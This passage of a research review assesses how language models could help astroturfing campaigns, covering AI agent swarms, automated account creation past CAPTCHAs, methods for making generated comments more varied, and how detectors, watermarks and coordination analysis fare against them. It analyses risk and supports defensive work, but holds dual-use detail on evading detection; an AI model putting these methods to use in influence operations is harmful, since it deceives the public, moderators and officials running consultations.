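A more direct reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI can now handle much of the distribution too. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision. Each agent would keep a lasting identity and memory, and the group would pursue a shared aim while varying its tone and content. The paper suggests that one operator could run thousands of these personas, posting at irregular times to avoid the patterns older detectors look for. *IO Factory* (2026) notes that developers can already connect language models to memory, tools and platform accounts, though it studies the resulting campaigns in a simulation.

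Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that used phone and email verification services to open accounts automatically on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram. X and Instagram usually added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines, but a paid service could often solve it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately. In a separate test, the team connected OpenAI's GPT-4o and an image generator to a commercial publishing tool. After the initial set-up, the system wrote, illustrated and published posts on every platform in the experiment without human help.

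These tests weaken the claim that accounts and posting require a lot of labour. However, the automated posting involved only one invented persona and non-political material, and a published post may go unread. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and access to platforms.

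Cheaper distribution could reduce the value of varied text. In the worked illustration, a posted comment costs $1, and raising the survival rate from 40% to 50% saves 50 cents per surviving comment. If automation cut the cost of posting to 10 cents, the same improvement would save 5 cents. The organiser could instead post more comments to replace those that moderators removed. Variety would keep more of its value where comments are hard to replace, or where a few near-identical ones could lead investigators to the entire network.

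*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which an organiser sends AI-written messages to supporters, who post them under their own names. The commercial platform LogiVote generates a unique comment for each user and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The organiser does not need to buy phone numbers or build false identities, but has to recruit supporters and keep them willing to post, and real people's accounts are harder to replace than fake ones.

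Kunst and colleagues argue that large campaigns used to rely on rigid templates, whose identical wording made them easy to flag, and that AI can now vary the message for each participant at almost no cost. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how many more posts avoid removal. Variety plausibly matters more here than in a network of fake accounts, because a platform that checks the participants will find real people with real histories. Similar wording may then be one of the few remaining signs that someone else wrote their posts.

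## Laboratory tests of how varied generated comments are

An organiser could gain more from a method that varies text if models are repetitive without it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto for a social media page about success. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models. They compared the responses using embeddings, which represent each text as a direction in space, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Two texts that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

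In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses to one request was above 0.8. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. An organiser who uses several models will therefore get less new material than they might expect from the number of models.

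Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Two product descriptions of one phone case share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer's group compared responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same request, between 20% and 32% of the pairs still had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither group collected human answers to the same requests, so the studies don't show how much more repetitive the models are than people.

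The two groups also disagree about the form the repetition takes. Jiang and colleagues' main example was a request for a metaphor about time, and they described the answers as falling into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of 750 responses used a river. The other metaphors were scattered, and included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Responses about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

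A model that produces one dominant idea and many rare ones is more useful to an astroturfer than one that produces only two clusters of ideas. If generated comments follow the first pattern, most comments on a new fee will be about its unfairness to poor families, but the model can also produce other arguments, and the organiser only has to elicit them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the measured diversity.

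*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models relied heavily on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhymes, though the less typical poems were far more varied. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models a test that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families tested.

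Preference training, which mathematically favours the most popular kind of answer, seems to cause much of the loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and preference training then reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, got answers that all meant the same thing. That range probably overstates how similar generated comments would be, since a factual question often has one right answer.

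Benchmarks such as NoveltyBench (2025) test models for human-like diversity. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of sampling rules, cites earlier research showing that even leading models remain much less varied than people. However, tests using metaphors and word lists are an imperfect guide to comment threads. When Tripto and colleagues had the same models write both comments on a video and general paragraphs on a set topic, the comments were less alike than the paragraphs.

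### Choosing the gist first

Intent Factored Generation, the method in which Ahmed and colleagues have a model settle the gist of a comment first, has two steps:

intent ~ M(prompt), at temperature tᵢ

comment ~ M(prompt, intent), at temperature tᵣ

The symbol ~ means the software draws a random sample from the model M. The intent is a short summary or a few keywords that the software adds to the prompt before the model writes the comment. The first temperature is normally higher than the second.

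For the fee on gas water heaters, the first step might produce the keywords "grid, winter, blackouts" on one run and "landlords, rent" on the next. Each set of keywords leads to a different argument, and replacing even one keyword can change the whole comment. The lower temperature in the second step keeps the comment about its keywords.

A user can get this behaviour from an existing model by including a few examples in the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues also trained models to do it, using about 556,000 Reddit comments on 14,000 news articles. The comments came from r/news, where every post links to an article, and the group kept only direct responses to the article. They used another language model to label each comment with keywords, then trained one model on the articles, keywords and comments, and a comparison model on the articles and comments alone.

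### Scoring diversity of meaning

To compare the results, Ahmed and colleagues needed a score that would ignore paraphrases. Their Relaxed Semantic Entropy (RSE) works as follows:

1. A language model judges every pair of comments as similar or different, in both orders. The pair counts as similar only if both judgements agree that it is.
2. The software links similar comments and treats each connected set as a group.
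3. It works out each group's share p of the comments and computes the entropy of those shares:

RSE = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model writes 15 comments on an article. Twelve make the same point, and each of the other three makes a point of its own. The shares are 0.8 for the large group and 1/15 for each single comment:

RSE = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 3 × (1/15) ln(1/15) ≈ 0.18 + 0.54 = 0.72

If the 15 comments fall into five groups of three, each group's share is 0.2 and the score is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Raising e to the power of the score gives an effective number of groups, which is easier to picture. It is about 2 in the first case and exactly 5 in the second. The highest possible score for 15 comments is ln 15, or about 2.71, when no two are similar.

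Linking comments into groups can understate diversity. One comment might say that the fee hurts poor families, another that the grid cannot cope, and a third both. If the judge finds the third similar to each of the others, all three form one group, even though the first two make different arguments.

Nonsense raises the RSE score, because a string of random words resembles nothing else and so forms its own group. RSE is therefore useful only alongside a measure of quality. It captures little of a writer's voice, although the judge's instructions mention sentiment, so the judge may treat an angry comment and a resigned one as different.

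### The test on news comments

Ahmed and colleagues generated 15 comments for each of 100 articles at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.3. They compared their method with direct sampling from the model trained without keywords, and with Diverse Beam Search, an older technique that builds several texts in turn and penalises each for reusing words from the others. They measured quality by the comments' coherence, as scored by Perspective, an automated tool for rating online comments.

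Their method kept the comments more coherent than direct sampling did at high diversity, and it reached the highest RSE of the three methods. Diverse Beam Search produced coherent comments that mostly repeated the same ideas. The group generated only eight comments per article with it because it needs much more memory. Eight comments cannot have an RSE above ln 8, or about 2.08, so Diverse Beam Search was somewhat disadvantaged in the comparison.

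Using separate temperatures for the two steps contributed to the gain, since the trade-off between coherence and diversity was worse when the group used the same temperature for both. They also tried the method through prompting alone, on models they had not trained for it. Instruction-tuned models had much lower RSE than base models, and choosing the gist first raised the score of both at any given temperature. These results matter for fake comments because an organiser is far more likely to use an instruction-tuned chatbot than to train a model on Reddit.

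Ahmed and colleagues present the comment results as a graph and do not state the overall gain as a number. The experiment shows that their method improves on plain use of one model, but they did not compare it with listing viewpoints in the prompt or using a mixture of models. They also left the Reddit users' own comments out of the comparison, although RSE can be calculated from text alone.

### Mixing models and assigning topics

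Tripto and colleagues made both of the missing comparisons, with different measures. They collected comments on about 7,500 English-language YouTube videos from 46 news, pop culture and technology channels. The comments date from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before chatbots could have written many of them. The group reports more than 2 million comments, but its breakdown by subject adds up to about 1.11 million human ones. The group chose highly ranked comments and removed spam, replies and extremely toxic comments, so the collection covers the more visible and civil part of the discussion.

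The group then generated comments for the same videos with 35 models from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It used five arrangements:

- one model with no assigned topics
- one model with a different topic or attitude for each batch
- several models, usually about 15, with no assigned topics
- several models, each with its own topic or attitude
- one model with no assigned topics but with changed sampling settings

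Each prompt included a summary of the video, and the group matched the generated comments to the human ones in length. Otherwise, a set could have looked varied simply because some comments were longer.

The topics and attitudes, which the group calls "aspects", came from the human comments. Software clustered longer comments by subject and shorter ones by style, and a language model described each cluster. A typical video had eight or nine aspects. For the trailer of a film about a Bruce Springsteen fan, 65% of the comments were enthusiastic fan reactions, 14% were about emotional connections to the music and about 2% were about South Asian and working-class identity. The models then wrote comments in the same proportions.

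The group measured variety of meaning by subtracting the similarity of each pair of comments on a video from 1 and averaging the results. It used a separate score to track repeated phrases. For tone, it used classifiers for traits such as emotion, humour and sarcasm, and a score that rises as comments spread more evenly across the categories. The table gives averages across all three subjects, with two of the ratings that human readers gave on a scale from 1 to 5.

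| Who wrote the comments | Variety of meaning | Repeated phrases (lower is better) | Variety of tone | Readers' rating: diversity | Readers' rating: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 4.12 | 4.28 |
| Several models with topics | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 3.98 | 3.60 |
| One model with topics | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.85 | not rated | not rated |
| Several models, no topics | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 3.58 | 3.12 |
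| One model, changed sampling | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.85 | not rated | not rated |
| One model, no topics | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 3.47 | 2.74 |

The ranking for variety of meaning was the same for news, pop culture and technology. Human threads were the most varied, followed by threads from several models with assigned topics. The gap between human threads and those from one plainly prompted model was 0.09. Assigning topics to that model narrowed the gap by 0.05, and also using several models narrowed it by another 0.01. Using several models without assigned topics narrowed it by 0.03. Most of the gain in variety therefore came from assigning topics.

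According to the study's main text, human comments ranked first on every kind of variety, but its detailed results show that using several models without topics produced a slightly wider spread of tones (0.87 against 0.86). The difference is tiny, and a wider spread of tones isn't necessarily more convincing. For example, too many sarcastic or sad comments could make a thread about a phone review less believable.

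Assigning topics also helped the models cover what people had said. For one model, the themes that appeared in at least one generated comment accounted for 73% of the human discussion without assigned topics and 92% with them. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the prompts described the human themes in advance.

Tripto and colleagues checked for this with videos published between November 2025 and early January 2026, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.2 proposed topics from a description of the video and statistics on the length of human comments, without the comments themselves. For news, comments from several models given these topics scored 0.62 for variety of meaning, compared with 0.65 for human comments. For pop culture, both scored 0.64. An organiser could therefore get a usable list of topics from a chatbot before any real discussion starts. The researchers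 did not test a single plainly prompted model on the new videos, so the gain over that baseline is unknown for them.

### Why changed sampling did so little

Changing one model's sampling settings raised variety of meaning only from 0.56 to 0.57 and increased the repetition of phrases. Tripto and colleagues conclude that randomness alone cannot make up for the narrowness of a single model.

Their test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The baseline already used a temperature of about 1.0. The changed settings used temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, often with a further limit that excluded unlikely words. Most of these settings made the model more predictable than it was at baseline, which may be why it repeated more phrases. They never tried a temperature above 1.0.

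Ahmed and colleagues sampled directly at temperatures up to 1.3 and got more diversity, but the text lost more coherence than with their own method. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which keeps the text readable by removing words that are much less likely than the best candidate. Even then, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase diversity, so this result is weak evidence about other changes that a user can make. The experiments suggest that higher temperatures add some variety, but that an organiser would gain more variety from a better prompt.

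### Diminishing returns from more models

Tripto and colleagues found that variety rose sharply with the first few added models and then levelled off. Their mathematical account of mixtures helps to explain why. Suppose K models write equal shares of a large thread. Two comments picked at random come from the same model with probability 1/K, and from different models otherwise. If W is the average difference between two comments by the same model and C is the average difference between comments by different models, the variety of the whole thread is

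W / K + (1 − 1/K) × C

The share of comment pairs that come from the same model falls quickly as models are added, from a half with two models to a fifth with five and a fifteenth with 15.

The results for threads without topics roughly show the size of the effect. One model scored 0.56, which can stand for W because the group chose a model at random for each video. About 15 models scored 0.59, which implies that C is about 0.592. On those figures, two models would score about 0.576, five would score 0.586, and 100 would score only 0.592. Human threads scored 0.65. No number of similar models would close that gap, because comments by different models are too much alike.

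Choosing models that differ more would raise C. The group found that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies, so three companies' models are a better choice than three versions of one company's model. The mathematics compares the mixture with the average of its members, but a mixture can be less varied than its most varied model. An organiser who has found that model might do better to use it alone.

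### What readers noticed

Automated scores may measure differences that nobody reading a thread would notice. Tripto and colleagues therefore asked two people to rate comments on 30 videos. For each video, the raters saw four sets of comments, one written by people and three by models, without knowing which was which. Each set had ten comments, roughly the number a viewer sees before scrolling.

The raters rated comments from several models with topics nearly as high as human comments for diversity (3.98 against 4.12 out of 5) and overall quality (3.83 against 3.97), and neither difference was statistically significant. They rated the generated comments less natural than human ones, at 3.60 against 4.28, a statistically significant difference. Comments from one model without topics scored much lower on naturalness, at 2.74.

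These ratings are the best evidence in either paper that variety makes a fake thread look better to a reader, but they come from only two raters and 30 videos, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in diversity. Agreement between the raters was moderate on naturalness and only fair on diversity. The group also had three AI models rate threads from the full collection, and their ratings put the arrangements in a similar order. But the AI ratings of individual threads matched the human ones poorly, so they add little evidence.

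The group did not show the raters any comments written by a single model given a list of topics. On the automated measure of meaning, that setup scored almost the same as several models given topics. The study therefore leaves open whether an operator with one chatbot account and a list of topics could produce a thread that readers find equally good, or whether mixing models improves the thread in ways that barely affect the meaning scores.

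### Larger sets of comments

When Tripto and colleagues increased the number of comments per video, diversity fell for every kind of thread, including human ones. The better AI setups matched or exceeded human diversity in small sets, but as the sets grew, diversity fell faster in the AI threads than in the human ones.

Some of the decline comes from the measures themselves. A long text contains more repeated phrases than a short one, even if the same person wrote both equally carefully. But this affects human threads too, so it does not explain why the models' threads became less varied than the human ones. A more likely reason is that a model returns to the ideas and phrases it uses most once it has used the obvious alternatives. Each video also had a fixed number of topics, so longer threads had more comments on each topic.

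Repetition is also easier to find in a larger set of comments, even if the model is no more repetitive, because a set of n comments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose one pair in a thousand is similar enough for a reader to notice. Ten comments contain 45 pairs, so the chance of a noticeable match is less than 5%. A thousand comments contain 499,500 pairs, about 500 of which would match. The average similarity score would be about the same for both sets. The closest pairs may matter more to an astroturfer than the average, because a few near-copies can be enough to make an official suspicious, though they may not reveal the campaign to automated detectors.

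The study had roughly 150 human comments per video on average, and at most 400. Public consultations can receive tens of thousands. If the gap in variety between human and generated comments keeps growing with the number of comments, it would be considerably wider in those consultations, but neither group tested sets that large.

A real campaign would also be more one-sided than the threads in these experiments. Both groups let the models agree, disagree or go off topic, as real commenters do. An organiser who opposes a fee wants 1,000 objections to it and cannot use comments that praise it or joke about something else, which leaves fewer ideas to choose from. Genuine opponents of the fee would also have a narrower range than a whole comment section, so a fair test would compare generated objections with theirs, which neither experiment did.

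### Other ways to get variety

Several other methods add variety without new training. In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, the user asks for several possible answers with an estimated probability for each, instead of asking for one answer many times. A model that has to list five different comments can't give the most typical one five times. Like assigned topics, this method requires only access to a chatbot.

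*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that generates a large pool of texts and then picks a varied set from it. The chance of picking a set depends on the quality of each text and on how much their embeddings differ in direction. For two equally good comments with similarity s, the chance is proportional to 1 − s². A pair with a similarity of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.91 and a pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.19, so the more varied pair is nearly five times as likely to be picked. In open-ended writing, the method gave a better combination of quality and diversity than the alternatives tested. It would give an astroturfing organiser a more careful way to filter out near-copies, and it could also select rare comments from the pool.

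*CreativityNeuro* changes the model's weights. In the test of unrelated words, this reduced the share of answers made up of each model's ten most common words by about 10 percentage points. Using it requires access to the weights, which in practice means using an open model.

No experiment compares all these methods on the same comments, so they cannot be ranked. Ahmed and colleagues and Tripto and colleagues used different measures, and an RSE score cannot be converted into an average difference between embeddings. Still, the YouTube results suggest that an operator can get much of the available variety from an existing model and a list of topics. Mixing models added only 0.01 to variety of meaning over that baseline, and it is unknown how much choosing the gist first would add.

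A published method for making AI comments more varied would probably help operators more if they would otherwise send the same plain request again and again. It would help them most with a few dozen comments under a video or news story, where the best AI setups already come close to human variety. Campaigns that need thousands of distinct voices have more to gain from variety, but current methods fall furthest short at that scale. A method that kept a very large set of comments as varied as a human-written set would add more to the risk than current methods do at either scale.

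## Experiments on detecting generated comments and campaigns

The best reason to think varied text would help astroturfers is that repetition has often exposed them. In *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, an essay for The Atlantic, Renée DiResta (2020) described how propagandists who needed a lot of text plagiarised other writers, recycled their own work and repeated phrases across accounts. DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, predicted that AI-generated text would "eliminate those tells".

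*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* made a similar argument about "copypasta", identical or nearly identical text that many accounts post. Copypasta often exposed networks of automated accounts, and some well-funded state propagandists later switched to more developed personas. The paper predicted that language models would remove this clue too, forcing detection systems to use other signals.

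*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) suggests that campaigns run by people repeat themselves because paid agents lack the personal motivation of genuine activists, so many put little effort into building distinct personas or varying what their accounts do. The study found similar patterns of coordinated messages in campaigns on several continents. With a language model, variety depends less on employees' effort, but a campaign still has to push a common message, which leaves something to detect.

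An early experiment supported the worry about repetition. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues (2022) generated campaigns with GPT-Neo, a free model that was weak even by the standards of the time. The campaigns evaded leading detectors that looked for clusters of similar posts. Because GPT-Neo was a general-purpose model, the result gives some support to Ahmed and colleagues' view that language models may have weakened this defence before anybody published a method for making comments more varied.

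### Judging one comment at a time

Message-level detection means judging from a single text whether a machine wrote it. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Many of these classifiers start from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Other detectors measure how predictable a text is by running it through a language model and averaging how unlikely each token was. People tend to choose less predictable words than models do, so a very predictable text is more likely to be machine-written.

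Short comments contain little text for either kind of detector to measure. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the average for a 20-token comment is about 4.5 times as noisy as for a 400-token article. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector that has done well in independent evaluations. Pangram works best on complete sentences and texts of more than 100 words, whereas a complaint about a new fee might have 15 words and no punctuation.

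*When Detection Fails* measured the problem on short posts. A team at Canada's National Research Council collected 11,000 posts that people wrote on Twitter before March 2022 about 11 divisive topics, including Brexit and abortion. They generated about 505,000 posts on the same topics with two OpenAI models and two Meta models. They used each model both as released and after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

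The team first compared eight detection methods under ideal conditions, in which a classifier could train on posts from the same model it had to detect. They then tried four detectors off the shelf, as someone who knew nothing about the model would have to. They also asked 250 people to tell AI posts from human ones. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-4o, the larger OpenAI model. People wrote half the posts in the automated tests, so guessing would score about 50%.

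| Detector | GPT-4o as released | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, a predictability measure | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

No off-the-shelf detector scored above 61% on any of the fine-tuned models. Classifiers trained on posts from the unmodified models scored 50% to 56%. Training on a closely related fine-tuned model helped more, but a platform is unlikely to have access to an operator's private model or anything close to it. The models date from 2024. Newer detectors may do better, though newer models may also be harder to detect.

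The experiment shows that short AI posts can become very hard to identify, but not that variety was the reason. The fine-tuned posts were closer to human ones on almost every feature the team measured, including length, emojis and contractions, so the effect of any one feature is unknown. Repeated paraphrasing alone did not make posts harder to detect. The trained classifier was 90.0% accurate when GPT-4o had paraphrased human posts once and 94.0% accurate after three rounds.

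Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, came closer to isolating variety by changing only the sampling settings of one small Llama model. They had the model write a counterpart to each of 2,000 human texts under 37 different settings, then measured how varied the vocabulary was and how well detectors performed. They scored the predictability-based detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

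Binoculars scored above 0.99 on several of the most repetitive settings, but 0.77, 0.87 and 0.92 on three of the settings whose vocabulary was closest to that of human writers. More extreme settings reduced the score to almost 0, but they often produced nonsense. A score near 0 also means that the detector still separates AI text from human text, but with the labels reversed. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold can correct this. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) also found that broader sampling made AI text harder to detect.

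The varied vocabulary caused fewer problems for classifiers. One trained on examples from all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each. But its average accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers replaced some of the human texts with news articles from another source. This classifier therefore had more trouble with unfamiliar human writing than with varied AI writing.

These results have limited relevance to astroturfing, because the texts averaged almost 400 tokens and the researchers measured variety within each text. A thousand comments could each have a rich vocabulary and still all make the same argument.

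Even a perfect detector of AI-written messages would not identify astroturfing, because it would flag a sincere resident who used a chatbot to write in a second language and miss a paid commenter who wrote without AI. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) avoids attributing authorship because detectors can lose accuracy when the language, model or phrasing changes.

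### Watermarks

A company that runs a model can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text that readers don't notice. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two new halves at each position, and makes one half slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can then check for the watermark by counting how many tokens come from the favoured halves.

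Short comments are a problem for watermarks too. If 18 of the 25 tokens in a watermarked comment come from the favoured halves, an unmarked comment would reach that number by chance about 2% of the time. An agency testing 20,000 human comments this way would wrongly flag more than 400. The same proportion would be almost impossible by chance in a 400-token letter, and it would be conclusive across 100 short comments taken together. An agency can therefore use a watermark to identify a suspicious group of comments even when it cannot identify a single one.

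Varying the arguments would not remove such a watermark, because the pattern is in the choice of tokens. More varied wording could even strengthen it, since the software can favour one half of the tokens only where several words would fit. Mixing models would make detection harder, because each company would need its own watermark and someone would have to check for all of them. An operator with an open model can leave the watermark out. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* lists a possible alternative, in which developers would spread "radioactive data" so that models trained on it produce detectable output.

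### Finding groups of accounts

Group-level detection looks for coordination across many accounts or texts, so it can work even when each comment seems genuine. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of detection research, it depends on the assumption that legitimate users usually behave with some individuality. A typical system works in four steps:

1. Compare the texts. Software converts the posts into embeddings and finds pairs with similar meanings. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) compared posts within a one-day window and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7.
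2. Link the accounts. Two accounts get a link if their posts match, and closer or more frequent matches make the link stronger.
3. Add timing and topic. The system checks whether the accounts also post at the same moments, share the same web links or take up the same subjects.
4. Look for clusters. It discards weak links and picks out groups whose members have strong links to each other, which an analyst can then examine.

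The last step can reveal clues that have nothing to do with the text. In one cluster that the TikTok study found, all the usernames had the same prefix.

Busy accounts need a correction, because two news outlets that cover the same war will publish many similar posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, a study of the messaging platform Telegram, calculated the strength of a link as

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

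where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by each account. Two accounts with 20 posts each and 5 matches get a link of 0.25. Two news outlets with 500 posts each and 50 matches get only 0.1, although they have ten times as many matches.

The correction is most useful when accounts post repeatedly. In a public consultation, most names appear once, so investigators can't look for a pattern of repeated matches. They have only the similarity of individual texts, the submission times and any technical records. Varied text therefore removes more of the evidence in a consultation than on a social network.

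The TikTok study's threshold of 0.7 identifies the most similar pairs, regardless of the average similarity. In Tripto and colleagues' YouTube experiment, even comments from a single model given a plain prompt had an average similarity well below 0.7, although the two studies may have used different embeddings. Making comments more varied on average may therefore not help an organiser avoid detection if enough near-copies remain.

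Matching posts do not prove deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordinated patterns can also emerge from genuine collective behaviour. Residents who adapt the same campaign letter will resemble a fake crowd, so a detection system that accepts their comments may also have to accept some fake ones.

### Adding up weak evidence

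Scores for individual messages can help assess a group of comments even when they are unreliable for a single one. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) found in *Lost in Transformation* that simple similarity measures no longer captured campaigns written by language models. They also found that imperfect classifiers could still reveal a campaign if it spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

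Suppose a detector flags 70% of AI comments but also 30% of human ones. If people write all 200 comments posted on a topic in one hour, the detector will flag about 60 of them, usually between 47 and 73. If AI writes 100 of the 200, the expected number of flags rises to 100, far outside that range, although nobody can tell which of the flagged comments are fake. If AI writes only 20, the expected number is 68, which is within the usual range.

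Text that sounds more human would weaken this approach gradually. If the detector flagged only 50% of the AI comments, 100 of them would still raise the total to 80. If it flagged them no more often than human comments, adding up the flags would not help. The off-the-shelf results for fine-tuned models in *When Detection Fails* were close to this level. The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which may not hold when many people in one discussion write in the same style.

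*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in PLOS ONE in November, presents a fuller version of the method. Grimme, at the University of Münster, inserted GPT-generated messages into real streams of posts, so that the origin of the artificial messages was known. A detector built on RoBERTa performed best. The method then combines the detector's results by user, time and topic, which can pick out a user whose posts repeatedly seem generated, or a new topic on which an unusual share of the posts do. In tests on synthetic campaigns, it recovered clear patterns of small coordinated campaigns.

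Grimme also applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The synthetic tests are stronger evidence that the method works, because the correct answers were known. On a real platform, some of the growth in AI text could come from ordinary people using chatbots, and real supporters of a candidate also post about the same things at the same time.

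*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) studied the same election and applied the two kinds of detection separately. It identified coordinated accounts and used an AI-text detector to help characterise their posts. In validation tests, between 87% and 97% of the posts the detector flagged were AI-generated. The researchers chose a method that rarely flags real users' posts, even though this meant missing more AI posts.

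Varying the arguments would probably affect Grimme's method less than it affects a search for similar posts, because the message scores depend on how machine-like each comment seems, not on how closely it resembles the others. Varied arguments could still make a campaign harder to detect by spreading the comments over more topics, leaving fewer in each group.

### Which signals survived more varied text

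Antonakaki and Ioannidis came closest to measuring how variety affects group-level detection. They inserted AI-written campaigns among real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels, posted in June and July 2025. A typical campaign had ten invented channels. Each channel published ten ordinary messages a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional claim.

The researchers varied the style of the messages independently of their timing and the number of channels. In some campaigns, every channel posted the same text. In others, each channel reworded the claim or restated it in the voice of its own persona. In still others, half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. They generated each campaign three times and ran five detectors on it.

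The detector that searched for identical text identified copied campaigns perfectly, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 on reworded ones. A detector that counted shared words and phrases scored 0.86 to 0.93 on most reworded campaigns when the claim contained a distinctive invented name, and 0.74 to 0.80 when it did not.

The detector that compared meanings was hardly affected by style. It had an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign whose channels posted the claim four times a day, including campaigns in two languages and campaigns with distinct personas. The operator of such a busy campaign would have gained almost nothing against this detector by varying the wording or the voice.

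Variety mattered more in quiet campaigns, in which each channel posted a vague claim once a day. The meaning detector scored 0.94 when the channels reworded the claim and 0.87 when each used its own voice. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of one campaign channel with rewording and 0.3 with separate voices. This is the most direct evidence that varied voices make a campaign harder to find, but the detector was already of little practical use against rewording.

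A platform could lower the threshold to catch more quiet campaigns, but it would also flag more genuine channels. To find eight of the ten channels in the quiet campaign with distinct voices, the detector had to flag about 32 of the 195 genuine channels (16.6%). It wrongly flagged 30% of the channels in one political group and none in another. A platform might reasonably decide not to act on such results, so varied text can protect a campaign by making mistakes more likely.

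The remaining detectors relied on timing and shared web links, which rewriting a message leaves unchanged. The timing detector scored 0.95 to 0.97 when the campaign channels posted within five minutes of each other, but did no better than chance when they spread their posts over six hours. An operator can change a schedule without any advance in language models, so that failure is not part of the marginal risk of varied text.

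Account data can also identify automation without relying on what the posts say. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) uses profile details and sequences of actions as well as text to identify accounts run by language models. Automated accounts often post, share and reply in regular patterns, so a record of their actions compresses into a smaller file than a human user's. Platforms can also check when accounts were created and whether they share an internet address. Outside researchers rarely see these records, so published experiments may understate what a platform can detect. In 2020, DiResta predicted that users and platforms would stop judging authenticity post by post and rely more on the identity behind the account.

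The detectors also depend on how varied genuine posts are. In a second test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed campaigns among 100 channels simulated by a language model. The meaning detector scored only 0.57 to 0.61. The campaign channels published more cover messages than in the first test, but the similarity among the simulated channels mattered more. The simulated channels' median coordination score was about 40 times that of the real channels, so a campaign no longer stood out.

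Real discussions could also become more uniform if many people use chatbots to write their posts. Repetitive models would then make genuine users look coordinated and fake crowds harder to detect. More varied models could restore some of the difference between the two, so a diversity method might help detection when ordinary users adopt it, even though it also helps an organiser avoid near-copies.

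### The missing test of varied arguments

No published experiment appears to change only how much a campaign's comments differ in meaning and then measure whether detectors find the campaign. The fine-tuning in *When Detection Fails* changed many features at once, and Dubois and colleagues varied the choice of words within long texts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis varied wording and voice, but the channels in each campaign all restated the same claims. A real campaign could instead give several reasons for the same position.

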